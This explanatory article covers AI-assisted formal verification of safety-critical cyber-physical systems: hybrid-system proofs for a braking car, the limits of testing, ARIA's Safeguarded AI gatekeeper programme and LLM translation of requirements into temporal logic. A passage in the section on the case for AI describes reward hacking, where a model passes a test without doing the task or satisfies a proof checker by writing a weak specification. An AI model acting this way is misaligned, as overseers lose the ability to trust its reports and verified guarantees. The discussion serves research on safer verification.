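# AI-enabled formal verification of safety-critical cyber-physical systems

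## What a proof about a physical machine says

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process, which control engineers call the plant. In a car with adaptive cruise control, for instance, sensors measure the distance to the car ahead and a program sets the acceleration. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, list examples from factory automation, medical equipment, power grids, aviation and railways. A programming mistake in any of these can injure people, so engineers want strong evidence that the software will keep the plant within safe limits.

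In formal verification, an engineer describes a machine mathematically, writes a requirement in a logic with exact meaning, and proves that the machine as described meets the requirement in every case, including cases nobody thought to try. Researchers have done this for train control, cars, air traffic management and robotic surgery. It has remained a specialist's activity because the description, the requirement and the proof each take a great deal of expert time. Large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft all three, and AI-enabled formal verification is the attempt to use those drafts.

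Proofs in this field show that a specification S holds in all behaviours of a formal model M of the machine, given assumptions A about its surroundings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia et al., 2016) describes a verifier as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no, with a proof of the yes in some tools. The environment is a separate input because writing it down makes the assumptions explicit, as Wing (2020) explains in *Trustworthy AI*. For a control program, the environment is the plant and whatever else acts on it, such as wind or other traffic.

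A proof about all behaviours goes beyond simulation. A simulation follows one run, with one starting speed and one sequence of decisions. A formal model leaves these open, and the proof has to cover every combination the model allows. But the result applies only to M under A, and somebody has to judge separately whether M and A are faithful, meaning that they capture what is really there. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) warns that in some settings it may be impossible to provide a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment.

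### Hybrid systems and temporal logic

Software changes its state in steps, while speed, temperature and pressure change continuously. A hybrid system is a model that contains both kinds of change. In *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, Platzer (2012) writes such models as short programs that combine ordinary assignments ("set the acceleration to −b") with differential equations ("position changes at the rate v, and v changes at the rate of the acceleration"). The equation runs for a while, the software makes its next decision, and the loop repeats. The programs can also include choices, such as "accelerate or brake", without a rule for picking one. A proof must then hold whichever option the real controller takes, so it covers a family of controllers.

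The specification needs a language too. Many safety requirements have the simple form "always": the distance to the obstacle is never negative. Others involve deadlines, and for these engineers use temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies it to measured quantities. An invented requirement for an emergency brake might look like this:

G[0 h, 1 h] ( gap < 40 m → F[0 s, 0.5 s] deceleration > 3 m/s² )

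G stands for "globally" and F for "finally". The formula means that at every moment of the first hour, if the gap is below 40 metres, then at some moment within the next half-second the deceleration exceeds 3 m/s². While the gap stays below 40 metres, a series of brief dabs on the brakes satisfies the formula, provided that no pause between them lasts longer than half a second. An engineer who wants the brakes held on continuously for two seconds has to put another G inside the first.

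### A braking car

In a small example, a car drives at speed v straight towards a stationary obstacle a distance D away. Its controller can accelerate at rate a or brake at rate b, and up to e seconds may pass between decisions. Braking is always allowed, and the designer must decide when the controller may accelerate.

A car that brakes at b from speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Braking therefore keeps it short of the obstacle exactly when

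v² ≤ 2bD

and Platzer proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. It is also the invariant on which the whole proof turns. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the system can break. If it also implies the safety requirement, then the requirement holds forever, however many times the loop runs.

Here the initial condition is an assumption: nobody can ask a controller to save a car that is already too close to stop. The step to safety is short, since v² cannot be negative, and so D cannot be negative either. What remains is to show that neither braking nor accelerating breaks the invariant. Under braking, v² falls at the rate 2bv, and 2bD falls at the same rate, so the margin between them stays constant. Under acceleration the margin shrinks. After e seconds the speed is v + a·e and the car has covered v·e + a·e²/2 metres, so the invariant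 survives only if

(v + a·e)² ≤ 2b(D − v·e − a·e²/2).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with D on one side gives

2bD ≥ v² + (a + b)(a·e² + 2·e·v),

which, divided by 2b, is the test that the controller needs. It may accelerate only if

D ≥ [v² + (a + b)(a·e² + 2·e·v)] / (2b).

The right-hand side grows with e, so a controller that reacts sooner than its deadline is safe as well.

At a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h), with acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 5 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the required distance is (400 + 7 × 4.02)/10, or about 42.8 metres. Braking from 20 m/s takes 40 metres. The car covers another 2.0 metres during the tenth of a second in which it may still be accelerating, and the speed it gains in that time adds 0.8 metres to the braking distance. If the controller decides only once a second, the required distance rises to 69.4 metres.

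In Platzer's logic the theorem fits on one line:

v² ≤ 2bD and a ≥ 0 and b > 0 → [(ctrl ; plant)∗] D ≥ 0

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star allows any number of rounds of controller and plant. The proof never replaces the letters with numbers, so it covers every car, speed and reaction time that meets the conditions on the left. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) presents the same car as an 18-line listing, with separate lines for the constants, assumptions, controller, plant and safety condition. It uses strict inequalities, so the car stops before touching the obstacle.

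The listing shows what the theorem assumes. The road is straight, the obstacle does not move, the brakes deliver b immediately, and the controller never misses its deadline. The controller also reads the true distance and speed. Xiang and colleagues relax this last assumption by giving the model two variables for each quantity, one physical and one sensed. When the model sets the two equal for both quantities, it describes the original car. If the line that equates sensed and physical speed is removed, the model describes a car whose speed readings an attacker can set at will.

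In Platzer's survey, where the obstacle is a stoplight, the printed acceleration test mistakenly swaps the positions of the car and the light, making the remaining distance negative. A moving car short of the light could never pass that test and could only brake. The safety theorem is still true of this useless car, and a proof checker would accept a correct proof of it. Platzer recognizes that a controller that never moves the car is perfectly safe, and therefore adds a second theorem stating that for any point on the road, some position of the stoplight lets the car get past that point.

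Researchers also apply the idea in this simple example to real proposals. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of distance rules for self-driving cars. For two cars driving towards each other, the proof's invariant is that the point where one car could stop is not past the point where the other could. The paper also shows that any smaller starting distance permits a collision, so the rules require no more distance than necessary.

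### Model checking, reachability analysis and theorem proving

The argument for the braking car uses theorem proving, which derives the specification from the model by logical rules, with symbols in place of numbers. The method works for unlimited running time and for parameters that have no fixed values yet, but a person or program has to supply the invariant.

In model checking, a program explores every state the model can reach and tests the property in each, so the result covers "all possible executions" (*Specifying Agent Ethics*, 2024). The procedure needs little human help, and when the property fails, it usually returns a run that shows the failure. It suits models with finitely many states, such as the logic of a railway interlocking. For the car, distance and speed take infinitely many values, and Platzer notes that exhaustive exploration of hybrid systems does not terminate in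 general.

Reachability analysis avoids this problem by giving up exactness. Starting from a range of states (say, speeds between 19 and 21 m/s and distances between 45 and 50 metres), a program computes a region that is certain to contain every state the system can reach within a set time, and checks that the region contains no unsafe states. If it contains none, the system is safe for that time. If it does contain some, the system may still be safe, because the region also includes states the system cannot reach. This excess tends to grow over time. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes numerical tools of this kind as very effective on nonlinear systems over short periods but weak when the running time has no bound.

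### The limits of testing

All this takes much more work than driving the car and seeing what happens. Testing works well for moderate reliability requirements. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) calculates that if the test inputs resemble those met in service, about 4.6 million tests without a failure support the claim, with 99% confidence, that the software fails on no more than one input in a million. Some programs are small enough to test completely. According to the same paper, a 32-core computer could take less than a day to test every input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags.

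Life-critical systems face much stricter targets, historically a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center, 1993) calculates how long it would take to demonstrate such figures by operating the system and waiting for failures. A system with a failure rate of one in 10⁹ hours will run, on average, for about 114,000 years before its first failure. The paper's example is ten times stricter, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, and gives an average wait of 1.14 million years for one unit or 114 years for a fleet of ten thousand. Demonstrating the rate would take even longer, because a single observed failure is weak statistical evidence. To claim a rate no higher than one in 10⁹ hours with 99% confidence,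 one unit would have to run without failure for more than half a million years.

Butler and Finelli review the main ways engineers have tried to get around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Applied to six experimental programs, that method implied that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the last bug that had to be removed to appear. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But testing would have to establish that independence. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than independence predicts.

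Butler and Finelli work out an exception to the argument. A system that acts only once a day, and that a tester can exercise in a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet their target. A reactor's emergency shutdown software may come close to this case. The braking car is the opposite case, since it makes ten decisions a second based on continuous measurements. For autonomous vehicles as a whole, Xiang and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate by Kalra and others that a safety case based on testing alone would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

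A proof does not establish the 10⁻⁹ figure. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can show that formal verification reaches such figures either, and that the choice between methods at that level has to rest on extrapolation or another kind of reasoning. A proof removes one source of doubt, which is whether the design as modelled meets its specification. A test drive involves real tyres and sensors, which appear in a proof only as assumptions.

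### Finding a proof and checking it

Someone had to find the invariant v² ≤ 2bD. No algorithm can confirm every true safety property of hybrid systems in general, and finding the invariant is usually the hard part. Checking a proposed invariant is far more routine. Suppose someone proposes D ≥ 0 for the car. This condition holds at the start and implies safety, but it can stop holding while the car brakes, because a car one metre from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies it and then crashes. The proposal fails the check whether a professor, a search program or an LLM made it.

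Designers of theorem provers build on this difference by leaving proof search to tools that nobody has to trust and checking the result with a proof checker, a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is organised this way. *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2017) describes a kernel that can only make single deduction steps from a small set of axioms and combine them. The user interface, heuristics and search procedures are outside the kernel. Some of the search procedures try steps that are usually but not always valid, and rely on the kernel to reject them when they are invalid. An LLM can also propose steps, and Kabra and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-5 to do this, with KeYmaera X checking each one.

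This division makes unreliable AI tolerable in one part of the work. A bad suggestion wastes computing time but does not lead to a false theorem, as long as the trusted base is sound. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. On the software side, it includes the kernel and the solver that settles the arithmetic at the end of each branch of the proof. Algorithms can decide this arithmetic in every case, but Mitsch and colleagues point out that the algorithms' worst-case running time is doubly exponential and that experts often have to simplify the formulas by hand.

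The trusted base also includes the specification and the model, which have no checker of comparable authority. Tools can establish that a formula is well formed or that two requirements do not contradict each other, but not that the formula expresses what the engineer meant. For example, the misprinted stoplight test would pass every check that KeYmaera X makes.

A verification project has three products that take a lot of work, the specification, the model and the proof, and AI helps with each in a different way. *Sciduction* (2012) explains where the human effort goes. Specifications are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent, and whether verification is finished often depends on whether the team has written enough properties, and the right ones. To model the system, the team may have to abstract away low-level detail in its code. People usually write the model of the environment by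 hand, and errors in it can hide bugs. They must also supply hints for the proof, especially invariants. Few people can do all of this, and Mitsch and colleagues expect serious projects to need teams that draw on robotics, control theory, software engineering, logic and algebra.

Little of that had become routine by the spring of 2026. That March, researchers met at Shonan in Japan to discuss LLMs and the verification of cyber-physical systems that contain learned components. The meeting's report, *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), lists specification generation and model construction among the tasks for AI, but also lists constructing formal specifications and performing verification at scale as open problems. An LLM that proposes a wrong invariant for the braking car wastes a few minutes, but if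 it enters a braking rate of 5 when the car's brakes manage only 4, the resulting proof is valid for the model and doesn't apply to the actual car.

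## The case for using AI, and the programmes that back it

Formal verification is expensive because it needs specialists to write models, requirements and proofs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems from attack, suggests that AI coding agents may lower that cost enough for formal verification to be used much more widely.

A proof checker rejects bad proofs automatically, so experts need not read the proofs that an LLM drafts and can spend their time on the specification, the model and its assumptions. For the braking car, they read a one-line theorem and an 18-line listing, however long the proof is. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis of a programme she directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search grows, and wants people to audit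 those carefully.

AI has also made the need more urgent, because it speeds up writing software more than checking it. Ammann claims that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Her example is Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Human engineers would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks to do the same. The example supports her figure for human teams better than her figure for AI, because she does not say how long the model took. Zheng and colleagues report that Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University made a similar claim about machines at the March 2026 meeting in Shonan. Johnson argued that one engineer with AI agents can now plausibly prototype a complete quadcopter, including its circuit boards, control software and manufacturing plan, which used to take teams of tens to hundreds of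 people. Johnson then asked how a government agency that buys such a machine will assure itself that the design is sound.

Developers train LLMs partly by rewarding answers that pass a test, and a model can learn to pass the test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who led the ARIA programme before Ammann, argues that a proof checker is much harder to hack because a proof has to cover every case, while a test suite covers only some. But Zheng and colleagues report that current verifiers mostly return only yes or no, so a failed attempt gives the model little indication of how close it came. An AI that also writes the requirement can satisfy the checker with a weak one, just as the car that never moves satisfies the stoplight theorem.

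The argument therefore depends on people reviewing specifications and assumptions well. Ammann wants AI to help with this too, by drafting specifications with people and pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. She accepts that the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are. Engineers at Collins Aerospace (2026), working on the US defence research agency DARPA's PROVERS verification programme, propose to make reviewing easier by having LLMs write higher-level descriptions as well as code, such as a model of the system's architecture or a specification of its data formats. A reviewer can see from an architecture model which components exchange messages, whereas in the code this information may be scattered across many files.

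### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) turned this division of labour into a general framework for AI safety with three components. A world model describes how the AI system and its environment behave, a safety specification states which behaviour is acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The world model covers the formal model M and the assumptions A, and the verifier covers proof search as well as checking.

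The guarantee can be weaker than a proof that nothing ever goes wrong. It may instead be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation:

P(the system violates S) ≤ ε

The definition also allows a single world model, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. In the braking example, a single model in which the brakes deliver 5 m/s² lets a car travelling at 20 m/s accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away. If a wet road can reduce braking to 4 m/s², the engineer needs a set of models, one for every braking rate of 4 m/s² or more. Putting 4 into the same formula covers them all and raises the required distance to 53.0 metres. This is more caution than the car needs on a dry road, but Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that, where feasible, the world model should allow for more than can really happen.

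Now suppose that ice occasionally reduces braking even further and that, according to road measurements, this happens in at most one emergency stop in 10,000. A distribution over models can include this figure. The proof covers all the other stops, so the probability of a collision in any one stop is at most one in 10,000, provided that the other assumptions hold. This number comes entirely from the road measurements, not the proof. For a target such as 10⁻⁹ per mission, engineers would have to know the probability of such weak braking to about that precision, which is the problem that Butler and Finelli described.

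According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model need not be complete, and the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system operates. A model of the braking car can leave out the radio, but it must include everything that affects stopping. Critics doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough for such guarantees. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* observes that the framework aims far beyond the methods structural engineers use to model forces on buildings and bridges.

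### ARIA's gatekeeper

In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to try the idea (ARIA, 2024). The programme aimed to build what ARIA called a gatekeeper, an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. ARIA hoped for safety guarantees like those people "have come to expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation".

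The programme had three parts. One would build languages for writing models and specifications, and tools for checking proofs. Another would give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. The last would use the gatekeeper in a critical cyber-physical setting.

These applications had a political purpose as well as a technical one. Ammann recalls that the original thesis was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. A working example in a power grid would have shown that society could have the economic benefits of such AI without giving everyone access to it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the intended demonstration as a way to deploy AI with much less risk than through a general-purpose chat interface.

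### From power grids to firewalls

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of the programme. It had planned to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, and then to choose one organisation for the £18 million. Shortly before applications for the main award closed, Dalrymple concluded that the programme would probably select nobody. The last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, were consistent with this. He now expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon without a dedicated team. Kabra and colleagues' use of GPT-5, a general model, to propose proof steps for hybrid systems fits this expectation. ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling.

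Some months later the agency also cancelled the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer way to access powerful AI, and it protects much less if anyone can get such AI without it. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. Software also offered quicker results because, as Dalrymple points out, feedback loops in information technology are much faster.

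His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for links that once had their own wires, which attackers can exploit. DARPA's HACMS programme had shown that verified software could resist attack. A verified firewall can stop forged commands from reaching a pumping station, for example, but it cannot establish that the station responds safely to genuine ones.

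Other work also focuses on computing infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* calls for proofs of security for the systems on which companies train and run AI, partly because AI agents might attack those systems. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a report on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure such infrastructure. A favourable answer would help the case for AI-written proofs about software, but this infrastructure has no plant to model.

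ARIA let the first-phase application projects run to completion and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. It describes one project, on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses for AI with safety guarantees. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test them. A verified system needs this groundwork, but the work described does not include a controller with a proof.

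ARIA's change of direction is good evidence of what the agency considered urgent and how fast it expected general models to improve. It is very weak evidence about whether AI can help verify a power grid's controller, because ARIA cancelled the phase that would have tested this. The agency's stated reasons do not include the failure of a physical application. The field has, however, lost one possible source of such evidence.

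### What the programme builds now

Ammann's thesis, published on 20 May 2026, still includes cyber-physical control, but as a later aim. She wants to move from software to embedded systems and then to energy, transport and medical devices "as the underlying tooling and capabilities mature", an order that suggests she regards physical systems as the harder problem. One design she has in mind combines a main controller, a simpler backup and a run-time monitor that hands control to the backup if behaviour goes outside set limits. A proof about the combined system can then allow for mistakes by the main controller, which matters when that controller is a neural network too complex to verify directly.

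The timetable is tight, as the programme ends in late 2027. The funding call that closed in July 2026 was for building and verifying security-critical components and for trying to break them. Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call in 2027. She expects the most important uses to come from other people after the programme ends.

Most of the remaining ambitious goals concern the tools. ARIA lists 22 projects on theory, which together aim to define languages in which people and AI systems can write models, specifications and proofs. The languages have to describe software that runs in discrete steps, continuous physical change, chance and neural networks, since a real machine may involve all four. Ammann compares the goal to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases.

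She also wants a new kind of database for the results. Existing proof tools serve people working on text files, while she envisages many AI agents working in parallel, each on its own copy of a large shared model. An agent would have to submit a proof with each new theorem, and the database would reject the theorem if the proof failed. After a change, the system would recheck only what the change affects. This would make the work much faster, but the component that decides what to recheck would become part of the trusted base. If it makes a mistake, an out-of-date theorem can stay in the database and still appear proved.

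### The Shonan agenda

The 23 researchers at the Shonan meeting of March 2026, all but one of them from universities, came to a more cautious view of what LLMs can do. They wanted engineers to treat LLMs as constrained components, not trusted oracles. Zheng and colleagues also report a distinction between AI that produces certificates and AI that is itself certified. If an LLM writes an invariant that passes every check, the engineer can rely on that invariant but has learned nothing about whether the LLM's next answer will be right.

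The participants considered it infeasible to fully verify machines that use neural networks for vision. They favoured splitting the system into two components. A neural network turns camera images into explicit statements, for instance that a pedestrian is 12 metres ahead, and a second component applies rules to these statements. Engineers can verify the second component by conventional means. Its guarantees depend on the statements being true, and the network gets some wrong, so the participants also recommended safety limits that the machine enforces while it runs.

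The agenda's near-term tasks include checking that formulas are well formed, generating specifications in fields that already have a formal structure, and translating code between programming languages with evidence that a checker can confirm. Later tasks include developing verified planners, which choose a machine's actions, and AI models of scientific processes that provably respect physical laws. The final task is to verify an LLM itself within a narrow domain. Like ARIA, the group put software before physical control.

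It also called for benchmarks that compare experts working with LLMs against experts working alone, on realistic tasks such as finding invariants and writing specifications. This comparison matters most to the economic case, because an LLM that finds a proof in an hour saves little if an expert then spends a week discovering that it proved the wrong requirement.

In all three of the meeting's themes, the participants complained most persistently about requirements. Verifying a system against a known specification is often easier than obtaining one that is complete, precise and meaningful. They judged "avoid collisions" far too weak a requirement for an autonomous car. An engineer has to decide which objects count, how much distance the car must keep at each speed, and what it should do when another driver makes a collision unavoidable.

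## Turning requirements into formal specifications

Suppose the engineers of an autonomous car have replaced "avoid collisions" with a more definite requirement, "When an obstacle is less than 40 metres ahead, the car shall start braking hard within half a second, unless the driver takes over." Before anyone can prove that the car meets this requirement, someone has to turn it into a formula. They have to identify the quantities in the sentence, match each one to a variable in the system, choose the temporal structure and fill in the numbers. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a syntactically valid formula with the wrong meaning.

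Before LLMs, engineers who wanted to formalise requirements automatically usually had to write them in restricted English. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), for example, offers hundreds of sentence templates and converts them into temporal logic by fixed rules. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that engineers then have to learn the template language, the assumptions behind it and the cases in which a sentence breaks a template. Older language-processing software could do some of the work. According to *Working Document -- Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (2025), a tool called Req2Spec formalised 222 automotive requirements at Bosch with 71% accuracy. LLMs may be able to translate requirements as engineers originally wrote them, without templates.

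### From a sentence to a formula

LLMs are good at picking out the items a requirement mentions, such as the distance, the braking action and the driver in the braking sentence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one for turning the craft or its solar panels towards the Sun and one for managing propulsion. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to translate each requirement into linear temporal logic (LTL), which is related to STL but older, uses true-or-false statements and counts time in steps instead of seconds. GPT-4o found 98.5% of the elementary statements in the experts' formulas, but only 49 of its 112 formulas were correct. Most of the errors were in how it combined the statements.

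The items also have to correspond to something in the software. "Obstacle" might mean a radar echo, a camera detection or an estimate that combines the two. If the software records braking as negative acceleration, a braking requirement written as "acceleration above 3 m/s²" would require the car to speed up. Many translation tools skip this step and leave placeholders in the formula. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping". The robot's software has a "backpack" and a "loading dock" but no "bookbag" or "shipping", so a translation that gets the order of events right can still be useless.

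English and colleagues measured the loss in three benchmark domains. An earlier tool, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time. When the variables had to match as well, its score fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue and 39% for a warehouse, where the software's names for items differ most from everyday words. GinSign scored between 93% and 98%. It uses a small language model to choose an action from the system's own list, and then considers only the objects that the action can apply to. But a new vehicle would bring new names. When English and colleagues trained GinSign on two domains and tested it on the third, it still picked the right object at least 94% of the time, but its F1 score, which counts missed assignments as well as wrong ones, dropped to between 61% and 73%.

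Numbers cause their own trouble. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, discuss requirements with phrases such as "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots". In standard units, a requirement that combines all three becomes

F[0 s, 1800 s] ( altitude > 3048 m and speed ≥ 102.89 m/s )

An LLM can make mistakes when it converts durations and units or does arithmetic without a tool, so ReasonSTL makes the model call a calculator for these steps. Of the 28,880 examples in Ye and colleagues' benchmark, 73% need at least one such calculation.

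Verbs of change are harder to handle with a calculator. "The gap is below 40 metres" describes a state, which may last. "The gap drops below 40 metres" may describe an event, the moment the gap crosses the threshold. If a car pulls out of a side road 30 metres behind a stopped lorry, the gap never crosses 40 metres, so a braking rule based on this event never requires the car to brake. Ye and colleagues treat "drops below" as an event only if the requirement explicitly describes a transition.

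ReasonSTL also reports a human check of translations of 100 English requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 got 53% right, DeepSeek-V4 got 50%, and ReasonSTL's own much smaller model got 53%. An automatic comparison with the reference formulas had marked only 26% of Claude's translations correct, largely because a correct formula can take many forms. Scores based on matching a reference can therefore be far too low. But even when people judged the translations, strong general models working alone got about half of these requirements wrong.

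### The trouble with "unless"

One of the requirements that Ma and colleagues examine concerns a navigation system with two inertial units. While the system computes angles from both units, the attitude angle must be a weighted average of their readings, unless the system switches to a single unit or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o produced, with the names shortened,

G ( dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps → average )

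where ∧ stands for "and" and ¬ for "not". The experts' formula was

G ( dual → ( average U ( single ∨ gps ) ) )

where ∨ stands for "or" and U for "until".

GPT-4o's formula requires the angle to be the average only at moments when the dual mode is on and neither exception applies. In the experts' formula, the dual mode creates an obligation that continues until one of the two exceptions occurs. If the dual mode goes off for another reason, such as a fault in the software that controls the modes, GPT-4o's formula allows any angle, while the experts' formula still requires the average. Ma and colleagues call such errors "silent failures" because the formula is valid and no tool rejects it.

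The experts' formula also has a problem, although two annotators translated each requirement independently and a senior engineer reviewed the result. In standard LTL, "p until q" requires q to happen eventually, so a craft that navigates correctly on both units forever and never gets its GPS signal back violates the formula. The engineers probably did not mean this, unless the mission guarantees that one of the two events will occur. The usual remedy is to write "p until q, or p forever", a pattern that Ma and colleagues include in their list of textbook examples.

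"Until" doesn't suit every "unless" either. In the braking sentence, it would mean that once the gap falls below 40 metres, the car must keep braking until the driver takes over, even if the obstacle has moved away. GPT-4o's moment-by-moment pattern is closer to what the engineers want here. The right translation of "unless" depends on what the machine is for.

Ma and colleagues improved the results with Req2LTL, which divides the work into steps. An LLM first identifies the overall scope of the requirement, such as "always" or "in navigation mode". It then repeatedly splits the rest at its connecting words until only elementary statements remain. An ordinary program converts the resulting tree into a formula by fixed rules. With GPT-4o, 99 of 112 formulas (88.4%) were correct, and with DeepSeek-V3, 86.6% were. Three other methods using GPT-4o scored between 55% and 65%. Req2LTL's score with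 GPT-4o fell from 88.4% to 65.2% without the tree, and to 58.9% when the model had to build the whole tree in one step.

Real requirements were much harder than the usual academic test sentences, on which the older methods had scored 90% or more. The real ones were almost three times as long, and 63% had at least two layers of nested conditions, compared with 10% of the academic ones. Ma and colleagues left out every requirement with an explicit time limit, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL cannot express such limits. Their 88.4% result therefore does not cover requirements like the half-second limit in the braking sentence, which are common in physical control.

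The 13 remaining errors all came from ambiguous or incomplete sentences. One requirement was for a control system to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. Req2LTL translated this as "eventually", which allows a delay of any length, while the experts chose "at the next step". Engineers who looked at the tree as a diagram could correct all 13 formulas within ten minutes.

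### Correcting the formula in plain language

Better translators cannot remove this kind of ambiguity, so someone who knows the intended meaning has to choose an interpretation. For example, *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) shows that "every request is followed by a grant" can mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at some later time. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) defines the task as finding a faithful translation rather than the authoritative one, because natural language does not determine a single answer.

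Most of these people cannot read temporal logic. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) therefore translates each formula back into ordinary English. An LLM writes an STL formula, and a second component, which is given only the formula, describes what it means. The user accepts the description or writes a correction, for up to ten rounds. In one example, the requirement is that a projector room's blackout blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". The first formula is described as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the LLM replaces F ("eventually") with G ("always").

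Translating a formula into a description is easier than the reverse, because a formula has exact intervals, thresholds and connectives that the description can follow one by one. The component that writes the description must not have access to the original requirement, because it might then describe what the engineer wanted and hide a mistake in the formula.

Ye and Yin tested the method on 500 requirements that experts had written for driver assistance, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. They used seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family:

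| Model | One attempt | With feedback | Corrections per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 |

The four stronger models improved from 81–89% to at least 98%, with fewer than one correction for every two requirements. The smallest model barely improved. Given a requirement that an exhaust fan run for the next 240 seconds, it produced a formula requiring the fan to run forever, and repeated that formula through ten rounds of corrections.

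This feedback came from a panel of three other LLMs and a simulated user, not from the people who had written the requirements. The panel compared each description with the requirement and voted on whether to accept it, and the simulated user wrote the corrections. The "With feedback" column counts the formulas that the panel accepted, so its scores depend on the panel's reliability. Experts reviewed 634 accepted formulas and confirmed 629 (99.2%), which is good support for the high scores, at least on these requirements.

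The content of the corrections also mattered. In a separate test on a smaller set, Ye and Yin told the model only that its formula was wrong and to try again, instead of giving it the corrections. Qwen3.8-Max's score fell from 99.5% to 89.9%, about the same as its first-attempt score in the main test.

The simulated user had an advantage over real users because it always had a definite requirement to judge formulas against. For 43 requirements with missing information, it used a complete version written by an expert. For the other 457, it used the requirement as written. The experiment therefore shows that feedback can make a formula match a clear sentence, but it provides much less evidence about engineers whose written requirements don't match what they intend.

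Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real people, using 40 requirements and all seven models. With the four stronger models, participants accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions, after 102 corrections in total. This shows that people can use the method, but they can still accept a wrong formula. To test the effect of careless acceptance, Ye and Yin ran another experiment in which the judge wrongly accepted 10% of bad formulas in each round. Qwen2.5-7B then appeared to succeed on 92% of requirements but actually succeeded on 62.5%. For Qwen3.8-Max, the loss was only about two percentage points because it produces fewer wrong formulas.

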